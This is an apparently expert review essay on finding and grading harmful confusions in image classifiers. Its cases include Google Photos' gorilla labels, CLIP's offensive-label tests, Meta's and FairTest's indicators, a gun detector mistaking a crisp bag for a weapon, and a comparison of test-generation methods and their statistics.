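On 1,512 images of skin lesions, the system cut these errors from 220 to 145, or by 34.1%. The paper describes them as dangerous diagnostic errors, but the two directions tell a different story:

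| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: benign labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin: malignant labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
| Prostate: benign labelled malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate: malignant labelled benign | 136 | 115 |

For skin lesions, the whole reduction in errors came from false alarms, which fell by 78, while missed malignancies rose by three. Such a small rise may be chance, but there is no sign of a fall in missed malignancies, which would matter most to patients. Taken at face value, these counts mean the system did more harm than good if a missed malignancy is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. The overall reduction for prostate cancer was smaller, at 12.6%, but better for patients, because 21 of the 24 errors removed were missed cancers.

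The added classifiers may also contribute less than they seem to. A ResNet-50 trained only to tell benign from malignant lesions put 89.4% of them in the right group, compared with 90.4% for the full system.

### Obvious errors and harmful errors

Whether a human would make an error doesn't determine how harmful it is. Calling dough a jigsaw puzzle is a major mistake by Vasudevan and colleagues' definition, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Foragers do mistake death caps for edible mushrooms, which can kill them. The reviewers could not have graded harm anyway, because ImageNet is a benchmark and its labels don't lead to any particular action.

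Grading errors by human standards is especially risky for plants, animals and fungi, because people are bad at telling them apart. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, the best human labeller scored 99.0% on objects but 95.4% on organisms, below both of the classifiers that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed. Peychev and colleagues found that confusions within their groups of similar classes accounted for up to 88% of a classifier's errors on organisms. Their program counts all of these confusions as minor, even if one of the species is poisonous.

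There are still good reasons to look for non-human errors. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cite research showing that people lose more trust in a program after an unnatural mistake. Testers are also unlikely to think of such mistakes in advance. How much harm the mistakes do depends partly on whether anyone checks the answer. A forager will ignore an app that calls a mushroom a sundial, but may eat a death cap that the app calls a Caesar's mushroom. Nobody checks each label in a self-driving car, so mistaking a pedestrian for a tree can be fatal, even if a person would find the mistake absurd.

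## Confusions noticed only after harm, and the lists written in response

Reviewers can grade only the confusions they know about. Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015, and a school security system reported a bag of crisps as a gun in 2025. People learned of both confusions because they had already happened to someone. After the 2015 incident, companies and researchers drew up lists of labels that a classifier should not give to people.

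### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app tagged pictures automatically so that people could search their albums by keyword. A couple of months later, Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found that it had tagged photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, the app had also been tagging dogs as horses, a similar but inoffensive mistake.

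Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, told Alciné that the error was "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen". This suggests that somebody at Google had thought of this kind of error, but the company had not tested for it well enough. In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former employees said that the training data had too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the app before its release. Another former employee said that internal tests years later showed that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and that Google fixed the problem before customers had access to the product.

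Zunger promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces and more care with certain words in photos of people. The change that outsiders could see was that some labels disappeared. The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) reports a test by the magazine Wired, and The New York Times ran its own test five years later:

| Test | Pictures | Searches with no results | Primates still found |
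|---|---|---|---|
| Wired, reported in 2018 | over 40,000 | gorilla, chimpanzee, monkey | baboon, gibbon, orangutan |
| The New York Times, 2023 | 44 | gorilla, chimpanzee, monkey, baboon, orangutan | lemur |

Google seems to have widened its block between the two tests. The second test was small, but a Google spokesman confirmed that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Apple's photo app behaved similarly, returning results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. The photo site Flickr labelled a Black man "ape" in 2015, and it apparently removed that word too.

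Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature that takes questions in ordinary sentences. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints about inaccurate results, but these don't show whether the block is still in place.

Google said it blocked these labels because their benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing "gorilla", at least for a while. She weighs how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype, and points out that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to someone. The argument is reasonable for a photo album, but it wouldn't work for a program that sorts pictures from wildlife cameras, where finding gorillas may be the whole purpose.

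As long as the block keeps the app from returning "gorilla", nobody outside the company can check whether the classifier has improved. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, suspects that Google and Apple can now tell people from other primates but don't want to risk their reputations on it.

Removing a label also doesn't change how the classifier processes a picture. Suppose a photo of a person scores 0.50 for "gorilla", 0.30 for "animal" and 0.20 for "person". Without "gorilla", the highest-scoring label is "animal", which is still insulting.

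A block on the names of apes and monkeys leaves out broader labels that can carry the same insult. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* (Kayser-Bril), from the organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes an iPhone that filed a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters under "Animal". Google Vision, an image-labelling service, labelled the same picture "Mammals". In most of the other cartoons tested with Google Vision, darkening a character's skin changed a human label to an animal one. The tests used a few drawings rather than a sample of photographs, and an iPhone had also filed a white colleague's children under "Animal", so the results are weak evidence of how common the error is.

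### Seven labels added to CLIP

CLIP has no fixed label set. The user types in some labels, and CLIP returns the one it scores as the best match for the picture. A user can therefore create new class pairs by typing another label.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), most of them at OpenAI, tested what happens when some of those words are offensive. They ran CLIP on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They gave it 14 ordinary labels, one for each combination of seven racial categories and two genders. They added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). With 14 source classes and seven harmful targets, the test covers 98 ordered pairs.

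CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures a non-human label. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The rates also varied greatly by race:

| Race category in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
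| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black people received non-human labels more than two and a half times as often as white people, which repeats the pattern of the Google Photos case. The crime-related labels went most often to white and Indian people, which a tester relying on familiar stereotypes might not have predicted. The two columns add up to almost the same total for Black, white and Indian people (30% to 32%), so a single count of "harmful labels" would hide which kind of label each group received.

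People under 20 were the most likely to receive either kind of harmful label. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the choice of labels contributed to this, so they reran the test with the label "child" added. Among those aged 10 to 19, the share with a harmful label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%.

The confusion probably arose because every ordinary label in the original set described a man or a woman, so none fit a child well. When no correct label fits well, a wrong one needs to match only slightly better to be chosen.

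Adding "child" could not have made any harmful label more common, because it doesn't change how well a picture matches the other labels and can only take pictures away from them. How many pictures moved, and who was in them, is more informative. Among people over 70, the share with a harmful label fell from 10.4% to 9.4%, so CLIP must have started calling about one in a hundred of them "child", which is still wrong but much less offensive than "gorilla" or "thief".

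The same reasoning applies to the seven harmful labels. Before the researchers added them, CLIP could not label anyone a gorilla or a thief, so the rate was zero. The 4.9% rate is for CLIP with those 21 labels and can't be applied to a photo app with thousands. In such an app, many of the pictures labeled "animal" in the test might be labeled "smile" or "portrait" instead. Conversely, a test that includes the label "child" will underestimate the harm from a product that lacks it.

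The number of labels also affects accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues tested CLIP on identifying celebrities, it got 59.2% right with 100 names to choose from and 43.3% with 1,000.

The labels users see also depend on the product's cut-off for displaying them. In another test, the researchers gave CLIP pictures of members of the US Congress, with 300 occupations as possible labels, and kept every label that scored above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4%, the highest-scoring labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a cut-off of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Users of a product with the higher cut-off would never see those labels, although the associations behind them would still be in the network.

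Agarwal and colleagues call their tests preliminary, and they used a version of CLIP from 2021, so the percentages are a poor guide to models of 2026. The results depend on the label set because of how CLIP chooses an answer, and this applies to any classifier that works the same way.

### Meta's list of harmful labels

Researchers at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, wanted a test that would give comparable results for different classifiers. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, took labels from the full ImageNet taxonomy and sorted some of them by hand into five types:

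| Type | Labels |
|---|---|
| Human | face, people |
| Possibly human | makeup, khimar (a head covering), beard |
| Non-human | animal, ape, great ape, gorilla, mountain gorilla, chimpanzee, bonobo, orangutan, monkey, baboon, mandrill, capuchin, lemur, swine, rat, snake, slug, and sometimes dog |
| Possibly non-human | dog, cat |
| Crime | prison |

The non-human type covers animals whose names would cause harm if the classifier applied them to people from certain groups. "Crime" is for harmful labels that belong under neither people nor animals, and has only one entry. Labels outside the five types count neither for nor against the classifier.

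"Dog" needed special treatment because the test uses two sets of pictures. Casual Conversations contains about 3,000 pictures cropped to show only a face, so "dog" is always wrong there and counts as harmful. OpenImages MIAP contains about 44,000 cut-out pictures of people in everyday scenes, some of them holding pets, so "dog" may be correct and someone has to look at the picture to decide. The list is not entirely consistent, since it doesn't count "cat" as harmful on the face pictures, where it would be just as wrong.

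The same problem affects the other labels, although less often. "Gorilla" is correct for a picture of a gorilla, and "snake" may be correct for a picture of a snake's owner. The harm comes from the combination of picture and label, so a list of targets works only if the tester knows what the pictures show.

To use the indicator, a tester runs a classifier on the pictures and looks at the five highest-scoring labels for each one. For each gender, age group or skin tone, the tester then calculates the share of pictures in which at least one of those labels is harmful and scores above a chosen minimum. This is stricter than the CLIP test, which considered only the top label. A picture labelled "face" with a score of 0.6 still counts towards the share if "ape" comes second with 0.2.

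Goyal and colleagues don't recommend a particular minimum score, because the right one depends on the use. A high minimum removes many harmful labels but also correct ones, and a classifier is useless if it never returns a label. They used 0.1 for their main comparisons.

They tried the indicator on several versions of a large network, trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, Instagram pictures with hashtags, or pictures without labels. On the face pictures, the networks trained without labels gave the fewest harmful answers. On the everyday scenes, the networks trained on Instagram pictures were among the worst, with or without hashtags. A developer comparing the networks with the same list of labels could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the test pictures.

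Goyal and colleagues warn that the indicator is not a complete test of fairness and will become unreliable if developers train their networks to do well on it. A developer could, for example, get a perfect score by blocking all the labels in the last three rows of the table, much as Google did.

### FairTest: ranking first and judging afterwards

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) had already introduced a tool that doesn't start from a handwritten list. The tool looks for labels that a classifier gives to one group of people much more often than to another, and a person then decides which of them are offensive. The Google Photos case is one of the paper's examples.

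For each picture, let *b*ᵢ be 1 if the classifier gave it label *i*, and 0 otherwise. FairTest fits the equation

P(person is Black | labels) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*b*₁ + … + *β*_d*b*_d))

where *d* is the number of labels. A large positive *β*ᵢ means that label *i* is associated with pictures of Black people, and a large negative one means that it is associated with the other group. FairTest picks the labels with the strongest associations and tests each of them on pictures that it has held back. It also corrects for the number of tests. Without this correction, testing 70 labels at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false alarms on average, even if the classifier treated both groups alike.

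Tramèr and colleagues tried FairTest on an image tagger with 200 labels. They ran the tagger on ImageNet photographs of 1,405 Black people and 1,243 white people, kept five labels for each picture and asked for the 35 labels most associated with each group. The report included these:

| Label | Pictures of Black people | Pictures of white people |
|---|---|---|
| cart | 4% | 0% |
| drum | 4% | 0% |
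| helmet | 8% | 3% |
| cattle | 2% | 0% |
| face powder | 1% | 10% |
| lipstick | 1% | 4% |
| person | 96% | 99% |

FairTest does not distinguish the labels that matter from those that don't. "Drum" may be listed only because more of the pictures of Black people showed drums. The researchers looked more closely at the pictures labeled "cattle" and found that none of them showed a farm animal. The last row is also concerning because it suggests that the tagger was worse at detecting Black people.

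The list that Meta's researchers wrote seven years later includes "swine" but not "cattle", so their indicator would have missed the label that stood out in FairTest's report. This is the best argument for ranking labels before judging them, although it rests on one tagger and about a dozen pictures.

FairTest compares groups, so it can't detect an insult that a classifier applies to everyone equally. Given CLIP's results for Black and white people, it would report the crime-related labels as a problem for white people, and a reviewer who looked only at the labels associated with Black people would miss them. FairTest also requires the developer to know which group each person belongs to.

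Like any test on a limited set of pictures, FairTest can also miss rare errors. It held back half of the pictures for its final check, and about 700 of those show Black people. A label that the tagger gives to one Black person in a thousand has an even chance of not appearing among them.

Reading 70 labels takes a few minutes, so a developer could use the list to compare one version of a classifier with the next and also use the ranking to find words the list should have included.

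### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

The lists and FairTest concern labels that a classifier gives to people. A classifier can also harm a person by misidentifying something they are carrying.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. An Omnilert gun-detection program connected to the school's security cameras flagged the bag as a possible gun.

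The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal didn't realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy, searched him and found no weapon.

Omnilert expressed regret but said its process had worked as intended, because the program is meant to put suspicious images in front of people quickly. The district's superintendent also defended the program, saying it had raised an alert for people to check. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, since the people who checked the image did reach the right answer. The system still failed, whatever the detector's share of the blame, because it sent armed police to a child after its own staff had cancelled the alert.

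The severity of this confusion therefore depended on how the school passed on messages. If the cancellation had reached the principal in time, the same wrong label would probably have taken the security staff a minute to deal with. A tester who had only the detector and a set of pictures could not have known which outcome would follow.

The confusion would also have been missing from any list of class pairs. A program that looks only for guns has no separate classes for crisps, phones or umbrellas, which all fall under "no gun". Its confusion matrix can show how often it raises a false alarm, but not which object caused it. ImageNet similarly has no class for waffles, so its matrix had no row for the waffles that a CLIP classifier labelled "waffle iron".

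Adding more classes would help only with the objects that somebody thought to add. A test by AlgorithmWatch in 2020 had given some warning of this kind of error. Kayser-Bril reports that Google's labelling service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun", but labelled it "tool" after the journalists lightened the skin. Google apologised and now shows the label "gun" only when its software assigns it high confidence. A developer who had learned from this case might have tested a gun detector on thermometers, and perhaps on phones and drills, but not on a bag of crisps.

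Google's remedy is also harder to apply in a school. A photo service does little harm if it fails to label a gun, but a gun detector with a stricter cut-off may miss a real gun.

A tester can work around the missing classes by keeping the target "gun" fixed and trying many different harmless objects, as DASH does when it searches for pictures that make a model detect something that isn't there. Suppose the tester films 2,995 people, each holding a different harmless object, and the detector raises no alarm. By the formula for zero events, up to 0.1% of such objects could still set it off. If a district's cameras record 10,000 handheld objects a day, that would allow up to ten false alarms a day, assuming the tester's objects are typical of what pupils carry.

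## Comparing the methods: cost, valid images and missed pairs

Testing a gun detector means fixing the target class, while testing whether a car misses pedestrians means fixing the source class and watching for any wrong answer. The methods for finding confusions suit different tasks, and some need much more access to the classifier than others:

| Method | Access to the classifier | Who picks the target class | Largest label set tried | Check on real photographs | Who judges severity |
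|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInspect | neuron activations | nobody (scores every pair) | 1,000 | labelled test images | nobody |
| SINVAD | scores | the tester | 10 with a target, 1,000 without | none | nobody |
| Mimicry | scores | the classifier's second choice | 1,000 | none | nobody |
| LATTE | answers | nobody (any wrong answer counts) | 1,000 | none | nobody |
| DeepMind procedure | top answers | the tester or nobody | 1,000 | up to 100 search results per prompt | a filter based on WordNet |
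| PromptAttack | scores | the tester | about 21,000 | 16 photographs | people, when choosing the pair |
| SD-NAE | gradients | the tester or nobody | 1,000 | none | nobody |
| DiG-IN | gradients | the tester | 1,000 | similar images from the web | nobody |
| RiskyDiff | gradients | nobody (any wrong answer counts) | 1,000 | only indirect, by retraining | nobody |
| SNAFUE | activations and gradients | the classifier's closest rivals, or people | 1,000 | photographs with pasted patches | people, for 100 of 5,100 pairs |
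| DASH | gradients | the tester | no fixed set (380 objects) | about 950,000 web images | nobody |

PromptAttack's figure of 21,000 is less impressive than it looks, because that experiment compared the scores of only two labels.

None of these methods rates how harmful each confusion is, so a team has to get those ratings elsewhere, for example from FungiCLEF. The choice of method also depends on access to the classifier. LATTE can test an online service that returns only class names. SINVAD, Mimicry, the DeepMind procedure and PromptAttack also need the service to return scores, and the remaining methods need access to the network itself.

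### How the cost grows

One run with generated images, as with photographs, tests a source class against every target class, so covering *n* classes takes *n* runs. A search aimed at a single target class needs a separate run for each ordered pair, or *n*(*n* − 1) runs. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 classes doubles the number of runs with generated images and roughly quadruples it with targeted searches.

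However, each run has to be very long to include a rare confusion. For a confusion with rate *p*, the formula for zero events gives the number of images needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

In the DeepMind study, the classifier labeled 0.0014% of the fly images from the plain prompt as bees, which makes *N* about 214,000. Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the rate to 0.72%, which reduces *N* to about 415.

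A good description saves more time than a faster generator. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured about 0.021 seconds per picture for the adversarial network BigGAN and 1.95 seconds for Stable Diffusion. If the DeepMind rates held for both generators, BigGAN would need 74 minutes to make 214,000 pictures of plain flies, while Stable Diffusion would need only 13 minutes to make 415 pictures of flies on flowers. These times exclude the search for the description, which took the DeepMind procedure a very large number of images, although a person who knows that bees visit flowers could have suggested it without generating any.

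Reviewing the results also takes time. At the DeepMind error rate, 214,000 pictures of plain flies would produce about 1,000 wrong answers, of which about three would be "bee". If the other classes were similar, BigGAN could make the pictures for all 1,000 classes in 51 days, and reviewers would have to check about a million wrong answers. Grouping the classes by danger, as the fungus and snake competitions do, lets a program set aside the harmless wrong answers before review.

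A targeted search needs fewer runs if it covers only a shortlist of classes. SNAFUE's list of clothing and traffic classes gives 100 pairs, whether the label set has 1,000 classes or 20,000.

### What people see in the images

A change in the classifier's answer is a confusion only if the image still shows the source class, and some comparisons of testing tools include no human check of this. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), for example, rates SINVAD and three other tools on four automatic measures, including attack success rate and the size of the change to the image.

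In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had people judge the generated images. They ran five tools on one class per data set: the digit 5 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), and pizza for ImageNet. Two people looked at each image, and images on which they disagreed were dropped. In the table, the first figure is the share of the remaining images that people rejected altogether. The second is the share in which they didn't see the source class, including the rejected images.

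| Tool | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 19% / 25% | 23% / 39% | 10% / 15% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 0% / 1% | 4% / 52% | 0% / 5% |
| SINVAD | a generator's latent space | 0% / 42% | 10% / 92% | 40% / 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | a generator's first layers | 1% / 47% | 19% / 63% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepJanus | outlines | 0% / 7% | 39% / 95% | not tested |

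People accepted 90% of SINVAD's house numbers as house numbers, but nearly all of those had changed from a 5 to another digit, so the classifier was usually right to stop labelling them 5. The ImageNet column is less reliable because each tool made only 20 images. People agreed on only ten of SINVAD's and rejected four.

The tools that change pixels do fairly well because they alter the original image only slightly. Riccio and Tonella point out that this also limits them to images close to those the tester already has.

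Maryam and colleagues compared three kinds of generators using the same search, which changes a generator's list of numbers until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Two people judged each image, under the same rule as above. The figures below mean the same as those above, except that they count images on which the two people disagreed as not accepted, so they are upper limits on the share of images that people rejected.

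| Images | Variational autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26% / 64% | 30% / 56% | 60% / 86% |
| SVHN | 61% / 88% | 64% / 82% | 77% / 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69% / 90% | 68% / 93% | 38% / 57% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 0% / 36% | 16% / 73% | 6% / 47% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 20% / 40% | 13% / 56% | 0% / 14% |

The diffusion model did worst on digits and best on CIFAR-10 and pizzas. The autoencoder's good figures for teddy bears and pizzas come from only 14 and 25 images, because the classifier recognised few of the autoencoder's starting pictures. The diffusion model had an advantage on ImageNet because the researchers had fine-tuned it separately on each of the two classes, so its results may not hold for the other 998 ImageNet classes.

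These shares are far higher than in the DeepMind study, where 4% of Imagen's pictures showed the wrong class. Imagen generated those pictures from a class name alone. A search keeps changing an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and the easiest way to do that is often to turn the object into something else.

One remedy is to keep the search closer to typical images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* tests truncation, which pulls a list of numbers *w* towards the average list *w̄*:

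*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*)

Truncation has no effect at *ψ* = 1, and smaller values give more ordinary pictures. Two people judged whether each image was a valid example of its source class. Lowering *ψ* to 0.6 raised the share of valid images from 11 of 25 to 20 of 25 on MNIST, and from 13 to 17 of 25 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST increase is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test), although 0.6 was the best of several settings. The CIFAR-10 increase could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.39). Truncation also made the valid images more alike. On MNIST, their average visual difference fell from 0.194 to 0.152, so a tester who uses truncation to get more valid images may miss unusual ones.

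### Checking the images automatically

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic checkers. Both use an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training images and reject any image that it rebuilds badly. The checkers agreed with people on 78% of the images overall, but they failed seriously in some cases. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including the six that people rejected. On digits altered by DeepXplore, one of them, DAIV, rejected 65 of the 75 images that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected.

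An autoencoder of this kind measures whether an image resembles the training data, not which class it shows. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used DAIV to identify many invalid images in the output of other testing tools, so their counts may be too high.

A newer approach uses a vision-language model as the judge. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images by changing the picture, the text or both. Its judge, Llama 4 Maverick, gets the original input with its correct answer and the changed input. It first checks whether the correct answer is still the same, without seeing the tested model's answer, and only then checks whether the tested model was wrong.

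The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the change had altered the correct answer. People who rechecked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending on the task and the type of failure.

Duan and colleagues also compared their image generator, VLTest, with a version of SINVAD they had adapted to the same kind of latent space. With the same limit on calls to the tested model, VLTest found 1.8 to 2.1 times as many confirmed failures. This comparison is fairer than counting changed answers, because the same judge checked both tools' images. But it doesn't show which tool is better at finding class confusions, because the tested models had no label set of a thousand classes.

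### When wrong images outnumber confusions

Suppose a tester asks a generator for 100,000 images of class A to measure how often a classifier mislabels A as B. The true confusion rate is 0.1%, but 0.5% of the generated images show B by mistake. The classifier correctly labels those 500 images as B. It also mislabels about 100 of the 99,500 images that do show A. The tester counts all 600 as confusions and calculates a rate of 0.6%, six times the true one.

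Checking only these 600 images is enough to fix most of the problem, which takes one person an hour or two. The result depends on two properties of the checker, whether a person or a program: the share *s* of genuine confusions that it accepts and the share *f* of wrong images that it also accepts. With *g* genuine confusions and *w* wrong images, the share of accepted images that are genuine is

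precision = *sg* / (*sg* + *fw*)

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 10%, the checker accepts 90 genuine confusions and 50 wrong images, for a precision of 64%. To reach 90% precision, it could accept at most 2% of the wrong images. If the true confusion rate were 0.01% instead, the limit would be 0.2%.

VLTest's judge would fall well short in this example, although its precision was high in the study. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that it accepted about 97% of the genuine failures and 28% of the other images, assuming that the rejections that people rechecked were typical. Its precision was high because genuine failures outnumbered the other images by more than three to one. At those rates, it would accept about 97 genuine confusions and 140 wrong images among the 600 here, a precision of 41%.

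A tester who knows *s* and *f* can correct the count:

genuine confusions = (accepted − *f* × flagged) / (*s* − *f*)

With 140 accepted out of 600 flagged, this gives (140 − 60) / 0.8 = 100, which is the right number. The tester has to estimate the two shares from a hand-labelled sample of the same kind of images, because a checker that works on wolves may fail on blurred house numbers. People are imperfect checkers too. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two people agreed on only 68% to 76% of the house numbers, depending on which tool made them. If two reviewers disagree about many of the flagged images, the tester should report a range, counting the disputed images as confusions at one end and as wrong images at the other.

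### Pairs that never turn up

Some confusions stay hidden however many images a tester generates, because the generator never produces what triggers them. Maryam and colleagues describe mode collapse, in which an adversarial network learns only a limited part of what its training images show. If such a network produced flies only on walls, its images would never reveal a confusion that depends on flowers. A generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier can also fail to produce the scenes that the classifier never learned to handle.

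Changing the generator's training data can help. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) blurred half of the MNIST digits and added noise to them before training their generator, so that it could produce poor-quality digits as well as clean ones. They then searched its latent space and found directions that made the classifier fail. However, they had to think of blur and noise before training the generator.

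Automatic checkers can also hide confusions. DeepJanus redraws house numbers in black and white. People agreed on whether 76 of these images were valid, and they accepted 46. Both of Riccio and Tonella's automatic checkers rejected all 46, so a tester who relied on either one would not have learned how the classifier handles such images.

Whether a search finds anything also depends on its settings. Maryam and colleagues ran their autoencoder search on MNIST twice, with initial steps ten times larger the second time. The search found an image that the classifier got wrong from four of 99 starting digits with the small steps, and from all 99 with the large steps. The classifier was the same both times, so the 95 failed searches in the first run showed very little about it. In tests by Weißl and colleagues, SINVAD stopped as early as its settings allowed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because it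 makes smaller changes when it isn't succeeding and eventually gives up.

A variety of wrong answers does not prove good coverage. Weißl and colleagues measured how evenly each tool's images spread over the possible target classes, and warn that adding noise to images can produce a wide spread without producing any useful tests.

Random sampling at least lets a tester put an upper limit on the confusion rate, but the limit holds only for the kind of images the generator makes. Suppose that 2% of real flies sit on flowers and that the classifier takes half of those for bees, so the confusion rate is 1%. If the generator puts only one fly in 10,000 on a flower, a sample of 10,000 images has a 61% chance of containing no such confusion. The tester would then conclude from the formula for zero events that the rate is below 0.03%, when the real rate is more than 30 times higher.

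A low rank is similarly weak evidence that a classifier doesn't confuse a pair. Among ImageNet pairs outside the 1% that DeepInspect ranked closest, about 1.1% were truly confused, compared with 1.3% of all pairs.

When a search finds no confusions, a tester can check how far to trust that result by running the same search on a classifier with a known fault, such as one trained with some labels swapped between two classes. If the search misses the known fault, the empty result means little. If it finds the fault, the tester has some reason to trust it on similar faults.
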